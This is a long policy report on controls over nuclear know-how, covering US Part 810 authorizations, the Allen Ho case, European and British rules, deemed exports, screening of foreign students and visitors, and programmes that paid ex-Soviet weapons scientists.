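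The subject of the engineer's advice matters more. The rule covers the reactor vessel and the components inside it, the equipment that controls the power level, and the parts that contain the main coolant. It also covers fuel fabrication, uranium conversion, enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production. The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) excludes the "balance of plant", meaning turbines and other equipment also found in a coal or gas station. The engineer can therefore explain how to maintain a turbine without permission, but needs permission to explain how to maintain the pumps that push coolant through the core. The rule applies to any amount of controlled technology, however small.

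He can also pass on anything already public. The guidance gives marketing brochures, books and talks in an open forum as examples. A document that customers can get only from the seller, and may not share without permission, does not count as public.

The American exemption for research is broader than the one in the suppliers' guidelines. It covers both basic and applied research, provided that scientists in the field would ordinarily publish the results. A university project loses the exemption if a corporate sponsor can remove trade secrets before publication. The rule also exempts an unpublished paper if its authors have clearance to release it and intend to publish all the results. An American scientist can therefore send such a draft to a colleague abroad, but it is unclear whether the suppliers' guidelines exempt this.

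### General and specific authorization

If the engineer's advice falls within the rule, he next checks whether the customer's country is on a list in an appendix. The Energy Secretary has given general authorization for the listed destinations, which permits a whole class of transfers in advance, so the engineer does not have to apply. Within 30 days of starting, he must report who he is, who the customer is, what he is doing and where, and when he expects to finish. He must also confirm that the customer has agreed not to pass the technology to anyone outside the general authorization without the Energy Department's written approval.

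The type of authorization required depends on the reactor's location as well as the customer's. In an example from the department's guidance, a Canadian company asks an American exporter for reactor technology. If the reactor is in Canada, general authorization is enough. If it is in a third country that is not on the list, the exporter needs specific authorization, just as it would for a direct transfer to that country.

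Specific authorization is decided case by case. An engineer would need it to give reactor advice to China, India or Russia, or to send enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country, even Britain.

| What the engineer wants to do | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Give reactor advice to a listed destination | A report within 30 days of starting |
| Give reactor advice to an unlisted destination | Specific authorization before starting |
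| Transfer enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water or plutonium-fuel technology to any destination | Specific authorization before starting |
| Help with a radiological emergency at a safeguarded plant | Written notice; he can go ahead if the department does not object within 48 hours |
| Give safety advice to an existing safeguarded reactor abroad | Written notice, and written approval within 45 days |

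The routes for emergencies and safety advice partly address the nuclear industry's complaint that export controls hinder safety work. They would not help someone advising on a new design.

An application for specific authorization describes the assistance, its approximate value and the plant involved, and discloses any foreign ownership of the applicant. The Energy Secretary can approve it only after finding that the activity would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree, and the secretary must also consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear exporters, reports in *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2020* (2021) that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also reviews applications for some destinations, including China and Russia.

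The secretary weighs whether the recipient country has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, belongs to the Treaty, keeps its promises and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The secretary also considers how much the knowledge would add to what the country can already do, and whether the country could get something comparable elsewhere. These last two tests are sensible because know-how adds most where the recipient is moderately capable, but officials have to judge them from outside the country.

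The State Department also asks the recipient's government for written non-proliferation assurances. For enrichment technology, the rule makes approval conditional on these assurances, black-box terms and a 20 per cent ceiling on enrichment. If the secretary approves, the engineer reports when he starts and finishes, or if he decides not to go. The approval never covers classified information or work that he has reason to know is meant to help with a nuclear explosive.

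### From restricted destinations to permitted ones

The 1986 version of Part 810, in force until 2015, listed the destinations that needed specific authorization and left all others open by default. The 2015 version instead lists the permitted destinations and requires specific authorization for all others.

The change matters most for countries that officials have not assessed. Under the old system, a newly independent state was open to transfers unless an official added it to the list of restricted countries. The Energy Department argued that the world had changed since it first issued the rule, citing the creation of new countries and the existence of states with limited ability to deal with proliferation on their territory. It regarded membership of the Treaty as important but not enough to put a country on the new list of approved destinations. Libya secretly pursued nuclear weapons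 while it was a party to the Treaty, which supports that view.

Exporters objected strongly. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the main American industry association, filed 80 pages of comments on the classification of countries and asked the department to withdraw the proposal and explain it better. EnergySolutions, a nuclear services company, said the United States was telling countries with a clean record of more than 70 years that it now saw them as a potential liability. The department replied that general authorization was an administrative tool to avoid unnecessary reviews of low-risk trading partners. That describes the purpose fairly, but a company in an unlisted country still has to wait months for advice that a competitor in a listed country can get immediately.

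The list has changed several times since. In 2015 the Department of Energy added Croatia and Vietnam, which had recently come under cooperation agreements with the United States, and dropped Thailand, whose agreement had expired. In December 2022 the Energy Secretary revoked general authorization for Colombia and Egypt, according to a later department rule. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore.

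Thailand returned to the list of authorized destinations in 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the determination on 13 April, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced on 16 June that the list now had 51 destinations. The department issued a final rule adding Thailand to the appendix the same day, according to Govly's *DOE Final Rule Adds Thailand to Authorized Destinations for Nuclear Technology Exports* (2026). The total differs slightly from the number of countries because the eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810* (2025) lists the IAEA as a destination and Chile only for activities under one agreement.

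### Slow decisions and unclear limits

Exporters complain most often about how long the process takes. *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined 89 applications from 2008 to 2013. The Energy Department missed its 30-day target for initial review in 80 cases and its 30-day target for consulting other agencies in 85. The median times were 71 days for the initial review, 105 for the consultation and 125 for the final stage, which had no overall target.

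Industry figures are worse. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* reported that the average approval time had risen from 130 days in the 1990s to almost 400. The institute's *Export Control Reform* said that other leading supplier countries took between five weeks and three months to grant an equivalent authorization. The institute represents companies that want faster approvals, but GAO, which had no such interest, also found long delays.

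The Department of Energy has since become faster at processing applications. Its *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2019) reported to Congress that processing times for approved applications had fallen by more than 40 per cent in a year. The average was nine months in each of the next two fiscal years. This average understates how long exporters wait, because the department starts measuring only when it has all the information it needs, and counts only the applications it approves.

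Few cases get a full review. In fiscal year 2020, the Department of Energy received 30 applications for specific authorization and closed 30 (Department of Energy, 2021). It approved 15, denied four and sent one back, while applicants withdrew the other ten. It also reviewed 568 reports on generally authorized activities that year, so most of the reported work went ahead without anyone in government deciding on it beforehand. The withdrawals may include projects that fell through for commercial reasons and others whose sponsors expected a refusal.

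GAO also found the scope of the rule unclear, which is a serious fault because exporters have to decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The 2015 rule and the 2016 guidance, both issued after that audit, settled some of the doubts. An engineer who is still unsure can ask the department, which normally replies within 30 days. But in general only a written interpretation from its chief lawyer binds the department, so informal advice that no authorization is needed gives limited protection.

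### Allen Ho's consultants

Szuhsiung (Allen) Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalized American citizen, advised China General Nuclear Power Company, a state-owned reactor builder, and ran a small company from his home in Delaware. In April 2016 a grand jury charged Ho and both companies with conspiring since 1997 to take part in producing special nuclear material in China without authorization.

The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) describes a consulting business in which Ho allegedly recruited Americans who knew how to design, make and test reactor fuel. In 2009 he told one of them, "do not openly announce this news", because he did not want to alert the man's employer. The next day another recruit wrote that they should check whether passing nuclear technology to China raised legal problems, but nobody obtained authorization.

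According to the indictment, the knowledge was then transferred in many ways. Two consultants e-mailed draft slides to Ho in August 2010 and spent most of September in China. On a trip in 2013, a manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, took reports that he could get only through his employer's membership of a research institute. Ho later sent him a cheque for $15,555.20 for two years' services. A retired fuel specialist prepared for his visit by mentally reviewing his old work. Others answered written questions that Ho relayed about laboratory tests, or helped to find errors in computer programs.

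Ho's guilty plea did not establish all of these allegations. In January 2017 he admitted conspiring to take part in the production or development of special nuclear material abroad without authorization. That August, a court sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a year of supervised release and fined him $20,000, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*.

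The work concerned small power reactors, fuel assemblies, detectors inside the core and software, although the charge sounds like bomb-making. China already had nuclear weapons, and prosecutors said the aim was to help the company develop components faster and more cheaply, so the case had more to do with commercial advantage than proliferation. It still confirms that people can go to prison for giving advice in person or by e-mail, even when none of it is secret.

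CNN (2017) described the prosecution as rare. Such prosecutions could be rare because most exporters comply or because investigators seldom find those who do not, and a single case is not enough to tell which.

### What officials can see

The alleged conspiracy lasted nearly two decades before the indictment, but the consultants' e-mails, payments and trips left records that investigators could follow once they had a reason to look. Although electronic transfers are no easier to stop than conversations, they are easier to prove because they leave such records.

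The Energy Department usually learns about a transfer because the exporter applies for permission or sends a report. The 568 reports from 2020 came from people who knew the rule and followed it. In 2015, the department conceded that many companies might have failed to report releases of technology to their foreign employees. The Washington Times (2014) reported that GAO thought the department might be missing violations because it relied so heavily on exporters to monitor themselves. Department officials agreed with most of GAO's audit.

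Exporters now have more reason to report their own violations. For most of the rule's history, the Department of Energy could revoke an authorization and the Justice Department could prosecute, but the Department of Energy could not fine anyone for breaking the rule. Congress approved civil fines in a law for fiscal year 2019, and the department set up the procedure in December 2022. The department's *Part 810 Conference* page gives a maximum fine of $112,131 for that year, which rises with inflation. On the same page, the department urges companies to report a possible violation within 30 days of discovering it, which may lower the penalty.

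A fine is easier to impose than a prison sentence because the government need not prove intent. Steptoe's *Critical US Export Controls For Civil Nuclear Power Projects*, a law firm's overview, warns that agencies can penalise each violation even without wilful misconduct. The risk of a fine should encourage careful companies to train their staff and check their files, but it is less likely to deter someone like Ho, who allegedly kept his recruiting quiet.

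### European and British law

The European Union distinguishes between transferring technology and providing technical assistance more sharply than the United States does. Its main law is Regulation 2021/821, the dual-use regulation, which also covers specifically nuclear items. Member states issue licences and punish violations.

Under this regulation, sending listed technology out of the EU by e-mail or other electronic means, or describing it over the telephone to someone outside the EU, is an export and needs authorization, whatever the recipient plans to do with it. "Technical assistance" is a separate category that includes advice, training and passing on skills. Providers need authorization if the authorities have told them that the items involved are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Providers who know of such a use must tell the authorities,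 who decide whether to require authorization.

A French engineer who e-mails a reactor drawing to a customer in Asia is exporting listed technology. If he flies there and explains the drawing from memory, the stricter rule may not apply unless there is a link to weapons or one of the military uses. A test based on what the supplier knows would often miss a customer like Libya, which did not tell its suppliers what it wanted a plant for. Part 810 avoids this gap by treating the drawing and the explanation alike, but as a result far more civilian work needs a report or an application.

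British law makes a similar distinction. The Export Control Order 2008, together with the older EU regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU, controls the electronic transfer of listed technology. Teaching or advising in person needs a licence mainly when the person providing it knows, or has been told by the government, that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

Under either system, Ho's consultants might have needed no licence for their visits to China, because nobody alleged a link to weapons. But they would have needed one for the slides they e-mailed beforehand if those contained listed technology that was not already public.

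### When a file counts as an export

An e-mail attachment sent to another country is easy to classify as an export. Shared storage is harder because the file may never leave the company's server. The EU regulation counts "making available" technology to people outside the EU as an export. On that wording, a company that gives a customer outside the EU the password to a folder on its server has exported the files in it once the customer can open them, even if he never does.

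Remote access raises the same problem. If the retired engineer works from home and lets the foreign firm's staff watch his screen, they can learn from the drawing without receiving a copy. Part 810 covers the transfer of "knowledge and expertise" as well as documents, so he would not be exempt just because he sent no file. Steptoe says nuclear contractors commonly break the rules through videoconferences and cloud-based collaboration platforms, partly because staff tend to think about export controls only when they ship equipment.

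A cloud provider may keep copies of an American company's drawing in several countries without the company knowing which. Since 2016, the US Commerce Department's rules for dual-use technology have not treated storing or sending a file abroad as an export if the file stays encrypted by an approved method all the way from sender to recipient and the sender does not deliberately store it in certain countries. Giving a foreign customer the key can still require a licence. British guidance reaches a similar result by considering the intended recipient's location rather than the server's.

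The 2015 text of Part 810 contains no such exemption for encrypted files. An engineer who keeps a dual-use drawing and a reactor drawing in the same encrypted folder therefore has a clear rule for the first but has to seek advice on the second. The Commerce Department's approach is more practical, because someone without the key can learn nothing from an encrypted file. However, it assumes that nobody breaks the encryption and that the owner keeps the key safe.

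Manufacturing files deserve the same care as blueprints. A modern machine tool cuts a part by following a computer file, and Part 810's definition of technical data includes recorded instructions, algorithms and computer codes. The file can include some of what a machinist once had to know, such as the order of the cuts, which a drawing of the finished part doesn't show. The recipient still has to know how to inspect the part and what to do when the material behaves badly, so these files probably reduce the need for tacit knowledge in making components without removing it.

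### Copies that nobody can recall

Licensing can control information only before its first release, and sometimes the government itself releases sensitive information by mistake. In March 2006 the United States opened a website for documents captured in Iraq. Members of Congress had pressed for their publication, hoping that volunteers would find evidence about Iraq's weapons that officials had missed. The documents included Iraqi accounts of the country's nuclear work before the 1991 war.

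The New York Times reported on 3 November that about a dozen of the documents contained diagrams, equations and long explanations of bomb-building, and that experts thought they went beyond what was available elsewhere on the internet. IAEA officials had complained privately the week before. The government shut the site down the night before the article appeared.

By then the documents had been online for weeks. Officials could delete their own copies but not anyone else's, and they could not find out how far those had spread. Carrigan's and Dennis's arguments suggest that a reader without trained colleagues would have struggled to use the papers. But a state with a programme under way could have compared them with its own results, and Iraq's account of its failures could have been as useful to it as the account of its successes.

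The Khan network's electronic files, some of them on weapon design, were even harder to contain because its members meant to sell them. Some were on computers that the Swiss authorities seized from the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan.

In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the Tinner files destroyed, and IAEA experts supervised the work. In 2009 the government disclosed that prosecutors had since found more copies in their own archive. Since the government had missed copies in its own offices despite wanting them all destroyed, it had little hope of accounting for those held by Khan's other partners and customers, some of whom investigators might never have identified.

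## Foreign employees, students and visiting scientists

A file can leave a country unnoticed, but the government usually knows which foreigners have come to work or study there. Under American law, showing one of them a controlled drawing is treated as a "deemed export", so an employer may need the same kind of permission to do it as to send the drawing abroad.

### An engineer asks to see a drawing

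Suppose an American reactor design company employs an engineer who is a citizen of India and a permanent resident of Britain. She asks to see unpublished drawings of the pump that pushes coolant through the core. The company did not need the Department of Energy's permission to hire her, because employment alone does not trigger Part 810, according to the department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*. But showing her the drawings does trigger the rule, because they contain reactor technology that it controls.

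The company first checks whether she counts as a foreign national. American citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and people with refugee status or asylum do not. If she received a green card, the company could show her the drawings without telling anyone. Allen Ho was a naturalized American, so this part of the rule would not have limited what he could see.

The company then looks at her other nationalities. Britain is on the list of generally authorized destinations, but India is not. The Department of Energy considers every country where a person has citizenship or permanent residence, so her Indian citizenship still counts despite her British residence. It generally would not count if she formally renounced it. If she were only British, the company could show her the drawings and file a report. Because she is also Indian, it should ask the department for advice and expect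 to need specific authorization. Drawings of an enrichment plant would need specific authorization whatever her nationality.

The company, not the engineer, applies. It has to describe the technology and give her citizenship, visa status, education and employment history. It also submits her written promise about non-proliferation and any confidentiality agreement it has with her.

She could avoid this wait by working at a nuclear power plant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) gives general authorization for foreign nationals at plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if they work lawfully for an American employer, sign a confidentiality agreement and have permission to enter the plant unescorted. It requires the employer to report their access to the Energy Department.

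When the Department of Energy created this route in 2015, it said that people seeking unescorted access undergo a psychological interview, drug testing and a check of their employment history. It refused to extend the route to other workplaces with lighter checks, or to people who had left a plant. An engineer might therefore be allowed to see reactor information at a power station but not at the office of the firm that designed the reactor. Vetting for unescorted access is mainly meant to keep unreliable or dangerous people away from a reactor. It may not be good at identifying someone who wants to copy drawings, and the Dutch security service found nothing suspicious about Khan.

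Changes to the list of generally authorized destinations also affect what foreign employees may see. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026) noted that the decision on Thailand affected pending applications for Thai nationals as well as for exports to the country.

### Two departments, two tests of nationality

If the engineer instead asked for controlled drawings of a dual-use machine tool, the company would deal with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under *Part 734* of BIS's regulations, a conversation counts as a release of technology, and so does a look at equipment that reveals how it works. The company needs a licence to release the technology to her if it would need one to send it to her country.

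BIS treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an Indian employee later gained permanent residence in Britain, the company treats her as British, even though she still has her Indian passport. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, add that officials will look at a person's family, professional and financial ties if the answer is unclear. In one of the FAQs' examples, technology released to an Indian visitor on sabbatical from an organisation under American sanctions counts as released to that organisation.

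| | Energy Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| People exempt | US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum | The same |
| More than one foreign nationality | Considers all citizenships and permanent residences | The most recent citizenship or permanent residence normally decides |
| When permission is needed | Specific authorization if a relevant country is not on the approved list, with an exception for vetted plant workers | A licence if sending the technology to that country would need one |
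| Employer's duties | Report generally authorized access; apply for the rest | Apply for a licence; in some cases, write a plan to control access |
| Research and teaching | Exempts published information and fundamental research | Exempts both, and also instruction in a university's catalogue courses |

Companies and universities asked the Energy Department to adopt the Commerce test. The department refused and said it would keep judging people with several nationalities case by case. Although the Commerce test is easier for employers to apply, a government that wanted to place someone in an American firm could get around it by first having that person settle in a friendly country. The Energy test would catch that person, but it also counts against people who left a country long ago and cannot easily give up its citizenship.

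The Energy Department also considers employees' citizenship when technology is shared abroad. Fluor, an engineering company, complained that an employee in a listed country could still need specific authorization because of his citizenship, even though colleagues in the same office did not, but the department kept the rule.

The research exemptions matter most for students. The Commerce Department does not control what a student learns in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory. Commerce and the Department of Energy both exempt fundamental research, but a student may need permission to see the data on a project whose sponsor can withhold trade secrets.

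### How well the licensing works

Few exporters apply for deemed export licences. A joint review by the inspectors general of several American departments found that Commerce processed 12,446 export licence applications in fiscal year 2003, about 846 of them for deemed exports. Officials seldom refuse these licences. In 2001 Commerce turned down three of 825 applications, although it attached security conditions to almost all the licences it granted.

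Nobody has measured how often employers fail to apply for a required licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) found that in fiscal years 2004 to 2009 the United States approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 "countries of concern", while Commerce licensed releases of technology to 3,178 people from the same countries, or about three for every thousand visas. Because many of the visa holders worked with technology that needed no licence, the gap shows only that violations could be common without Commerce knowing.

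The US Commerce Department screened 54,000 visa applications for possible deemed exports in 2001 but only 150 in 2009, after it decided to follow up intelligence leads instead. In 2006 it began a programme to check whether employers kept to their licence conditions, but dropped it after 2007, citing its budget. Over the six years that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releasing technology to foreign nationals, and barred one company and two people from exporting for 20 years.

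Careful employers had trouble too. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, applied for 37 licences on Commerce's advice. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before telling the agency that it did not need to apply.

After the audit, the government began asking employers who sponsor skilled foreign workers to certify on the immigration form that they had checked whether a licence was needed. This should reach small firms that had never heard of deemed exports, but it does not help officials find an employer who answers incorrectly.

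The evidence on universities is similarly thin. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) cited an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost" on the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* objected that GAO's investigation of university research had not identified a single violation. That is a fair point against the alarm in the report, although an auditor would find it very hard to detect an unrecorded conversation in a laboratory.

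### Visitors to the weapons laboratories

The American weapons laboratories receive thousands of foreign scientists for unclassified work. In 1988, GAO reported major weaknesses in how the laboratories handled these visits, and it reported on them again in September 1997. By then Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were receiving about 5,900 foreign visitors a year, up from 3,800 in the late 1980s. The number from countries the Energy Department considered sensitive had more than tripled, to about 1,800.

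The Department of Energy normally required a background check of intelligence and police files before someone from a sensitive country visited. In 1994 it let Los Alamos and Sandia skip most of these checks to reduce a backlog. GAO found that the two laboratories then obtained checks for only about 5 per cent of visitors from sensitive countries. At least 13 people with suspected links to foreign intelligence services visited without a check.

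The 5 per cent figure measures how often the laboratories checked visitors, and the deemed export audits have no equivalent. The figure does not measure how many secrets were lost, and GAO did not show that the 13 people had learned anything they should not have. The laboratories also had legitimate reasons to invite foreigners. After 1991, for example, they worked with Russian scientists to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, which would have been difficult without meeting them.

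Congress has since moved from checking visitors towards excluding them. Since April 2025, a defence law passed in December 2024 has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories and production plants, unless the government grants a waiver. At the Energy Department's other laboratories, officials review foreign visits according to the person, the subject and the country. In January 2025 the department put South Korea, an American ally, in the lowest category of its sensitive countries. South Koreans then needed extra review before they could visit or work with the laboratories, but they were not banned.

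A ban by nationality is easy to apply and does not depend on finding anything suspicious in a person's files. But it also excludes the people whose work the laboratories might most want to understand, and it does not stop a Chinese or Russian recruit who holds another country's passport.

### Screening students before they arrive

A visa officer can refuse a foreign student before any supplier has to decide which documents to show the student. American consulates send applications in sensitive subjects to Washington for a security check known as Visas Mantis. In a random sample of 71 cases from spring 2003, GAO found that the check took 67 days on average, long enough for a student to miss the start of a course. By November 2004 the average was about 15 days. The delay was therefore mostly administrative, and more staff and better computers could reduce it.

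A 2012 law requires the United States to refuse visas to Iranian citizens who want to study for a career in Iran's energy sector, or in nuclear science or engineering in Iran. Refusal depends on what applicants plan to do after graduating, which they may not know and can easily lie about. Since June 2025, a separate presidential proclamation has suspended entry for most Iranians, including students.

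Britain screens foreign postgraduates and researchers by subject through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which began in November 2007. Many foreign postgraduates must get a certificate before they apply for a visa or start certain courses. The Foreign Office considers each applicant's proposed research and background. Citizens of the European Union and of some other countries, including the United States and Japan, are exempt. The government widened the scheme in 2020 to cover advanced conventional weapons technology, and in 2021 to cover visiting researchers and academic staff.

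Figures released under freedom of information law show that the Foreign Office refused 13 Chinese applicants in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. Part of the rise must come from the wider rules, because more people had to apply for more reasons. The figures do not show how many of those refused would have taken useful knowledge home, and the Foreign Office does not normally explain its decisions.

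Screening by subject can cover training that ordinary export controls miss, such as the fluorine chemistry that Libyan scientists studied abroad in the 1980s. British officials could now at least ask why a government with little chemical industry wanted several people trained in that field.

### The Dutch ban on Iranians

In resolution 1737 of December 2006, the UN Security Council ordered all states to "exercise vigilance and prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its missiles. The resolution did not list the subjects or explain how a university should apply the rule.

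In 2008 the Dutch government barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and from certain university courses unless they obtained an exemption. The ban also applied to dual Dutch-Iranian nationals. A group of scholars and students of Iranian origin sued the state.

The district court in The Hague ruled for the plaintiffs in February 2010. It accepted that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was a legitimate aim, but found that the state had not justified treating all Iranians as a risk, regardless of their ties to the Iranian government. The rule also did nothing about people of other nationalities who might pass the same knowledge to Iran. The court held that the rule was discriminatory under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

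The state had a serious argument on appeal, because Security Council obligations override other treaties under the UN Charter and the resolution itself singled out Iranian nationals. The court of appeal rejected this argument in 2011, as did the Supreme Court in December 2012. The Supreme Court reasoned that the resolution specified what states had to prevent but let them choose how. Because the Netherlands could have complied by less discriminatory means, the resolution did not excuse its choice. Distinguishing people by nationality alone required very strong reasons, and the state had not given them.

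The ruling still allowed governments to refuse individual Iranian students because of their background, their sponsor or the knowledge they would acquire, such as centrifuge technology. Britain was already assessing applicants individually when the Dutch introduced their ban, which made it harder to argue that only a ban would work. The Netherlands later also adopted case-by-case screening.

The limit on teaching Iranians lapsed in January 2016, when the nuclear deal with Iran took effect. Britain, France and Germany began restoring the old UN sanctions in August 2025, and the resolutions, including 1737, returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China say the restoration was invalid. European universities therefore have to treat the teaching limit as binding again, but the Russian government will probably tell its universities that no such limit exists. This disagreement could matter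 more than any Dutch court ruling, because much of Iran's nuclear training took place at Russian reactor sites.

### Limits on North Korean science

The Security Council has been more specific about North Korea. It restricted specialised teaching for North Koreans in 2009 and clarified in March 2016 that this included advanced physics, nuclear engineering, aerospace engineering and advanced computer simulation. Resolution 2321 added advanced materials science and several branches of engineering that November.

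Resolution 2321 also requires states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people or groups that North Korea's government sponsors, except for medical exchanges. A Security Council committee can approve exceptions for nuclear, aerospace and advanced manufacturing work. In other fields, a state can allow a project if it determines that the work would not help North Korea's weapons programs and notifies the committee beforehand. Because nearly every North Korean scientist works for the state, the rule covers almost all joint research with North Koreans.

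These limits are still in force, but the UN has lost its main means of checking them. Russia vetoed renewal of the expert panel that investigated violations, and the panel closed at the end of April 2024. That October, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team, which can publish its findings but has no UN mandate.

Published papers are one of the few ways for outsiders to see such cooperation. *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018) identifies more than 1,000 papers that North Koreans published with foreign colleagues between 1958 and April 2018, most of them with partners in China. It identifies at least 100 on subjects that could matter to weapons or other military work.

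Anyone can repeat the method without secret intelligence, and a university can use it to check its own staff. But it counts papers, which record only part of the contact between their authors. The study could not show whether a North Korean author worked on weapons or taught colleagues who did. It also could not count students who published nothing or partnerships whose members had reason to hide them, which are the cases that would most worry an export control official.

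A paper's subject does not establish a violation either. Much of the literature appeared before the 2016 rules, and a paper published in 2017 might describe work finished before then. The 100 papers are best read as leads for investigators. North Korea could read the published results anyway, so any harm would have come from what its scientists learned while doing the research.

### Transfers prevented and people turned away

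No audit or study described here counts the transfers that these controls prevented. Refusing a student does not show what he would have done with access, and locking a drawing away leaves no record of any spy it kept out. Commerce approves nearly every application, which could mean that the system achieves little or that employers do not apply when they expect a refusal.

The history gives better reasons to think that such controls can work. Training abroad helped many nuclear programmes, and Khan learned his trade in an Amsterdam office. His case does not fully support either side of the argument about nationality. An individual security check cleared him. Urenco's stricter rule for citizens of other countries might have stopped him, but it only required closer scrutiny and did not ban Pakistanis.

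The burdens are easier to see, although nobody has added them up either. AREVA, a French nuclear company with American operations, told the Energy Department that jobs requiring critical skills might go unfilled because more of its foreign staff would need specific authorization. Companies have an interest in making this argument, but the department did not dispute that the burden was real.

Refusing a foreign student can also deprive the host country of a future scientist. Michael Finn of the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education used tax records to track foreigners who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States in 2006. Five years later, about 85 per cent of the Chinese graduates and 92 per cent of the Iranians were still in the country. A blanket ban would therefore mostly exclude people who are likely to contribute to American science rather than to Chinese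 or Iranian science. However, a weapon programme might need only a few of those who go home, so high stay rates offer limited reassurance in the most sensitive subjects.

This favours strict limits on a small amount of knowledge, such as how to make centrifuge rotors, rather than broad limits on who may study physics. An employer can keep a foreign metallurgist away from rotor drawings and still benefit from most of her work. But it has to keep enforcing the limit after she becomes a trusted colleague, which FDO did not do when it needed someone to translate its German documents.

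## Paying weapons scientists to stay in civilian work

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people already knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and many had lost their pay. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Livermore analyst Deborah Ball. Limits on foreign students and employees are meant to stop people from learning something sensitive, so they could not address what these people already knew. Western governments instead paid for civilian research to reduce the temptation to sell that knowledge.

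The main channel was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992. It funded its first projects in 1994, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed a year later. Officials at the centres estimated that the Soviet Union had left behind between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists, a range too wide for anyone to know what share of them the grants reached.

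### From proposal to payment

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how scientists applied for project funding. A team wrote a proposal and sent it through their institute to their own government, which had to approve it and certify which members had weapons expertise. The centre then passed the proposal to the funding governments.

In Washington, officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments checked whether the institute was also working with Iran on anything sensitive, whether the science was good and whether the results could help a weapon programme. They rejected a plan for a rocket that could launch several satellites, because it could also have launched several warheads. They generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team. Before a board meeting in March 2001, the officials reviewed 148 proposals and found that 92 met their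 criteria, but had enough money to fund only 31.

After the centre's governing board approved a project, the team and the centre's staff agreed on a detailed work plan. Each American-funded project had a Western partner, from a company or a government agency, who followed the research and sometimes did part of it. The team submitted financial reports every quarter. The centre paid the scientists through their personal bank accounts, so the institute could not keep their wages. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average wage in Russia was about $4.

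The centre's staff visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in confidence and checked their timesheets. American auditors examined a sample. But institutes had 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, and nobody could inspect records of the scientists' other work. The agreements did not forbid Russian scientists to continue nuclear weapons research for their institutes.

Most of the grant-funded work was part-time. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters worked 100 days or fewer, and nearly half worked 50 or fewer. Fifty days' pay still came to roughly $1,000, about what an average Russian worker earned in a year. A grant could therefore relieve hardship while leaving most of a scientist's time free. The State Department told GAO that monitoring participants outside their projects would be impractical. That is reasonable, but it means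 officials would probably not have noticed a grant holder who was also advising a foreign government.

By March 2001 the two centres had received $328.5 million for projects, nearly half of it from the United States, and had employed about 21,000 senior scientists. The Moscow centre had allocated $836 million by 2010, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a specialist blog.

### Who received the money

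The United States also ran its own programmes. The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, paired former Soviet institutes with American companies and laboratories in the hope of creating permanent commercial jobs. The department's Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to bring civilian work to Russia's closed nuclear cities from 1998 until 2006. Two Defense Department programmes helped convert weapons facilities to civilian production.

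All of these programmes were supposed to create lasting jobs outside weapons work. But the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* argues that the science centres and the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention drifted towards short research contracts, which were easier to arrange and count. Officials could report that tens of thousands of scientists had been "engaged", but never that more than a few thousand jobs had been created. Short contracts also suited younger people who expected to stay in the weapons complex and had little reason to sell their skills abroad.

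GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit of the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, provides the strongest evidence that money went to the wrong people. In payment records for 97 projects, the auditors found that 54 per cent of the 6,453 participants had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. These people had received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors contacted said the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, some of whom might otherwise have moved to the West, and helped keep their facilities running. A physicist at an American university would have been no more likely to work for Iran than one at a Russian weapons institute, so paying him to stay in Russia did little for non-proliferation.

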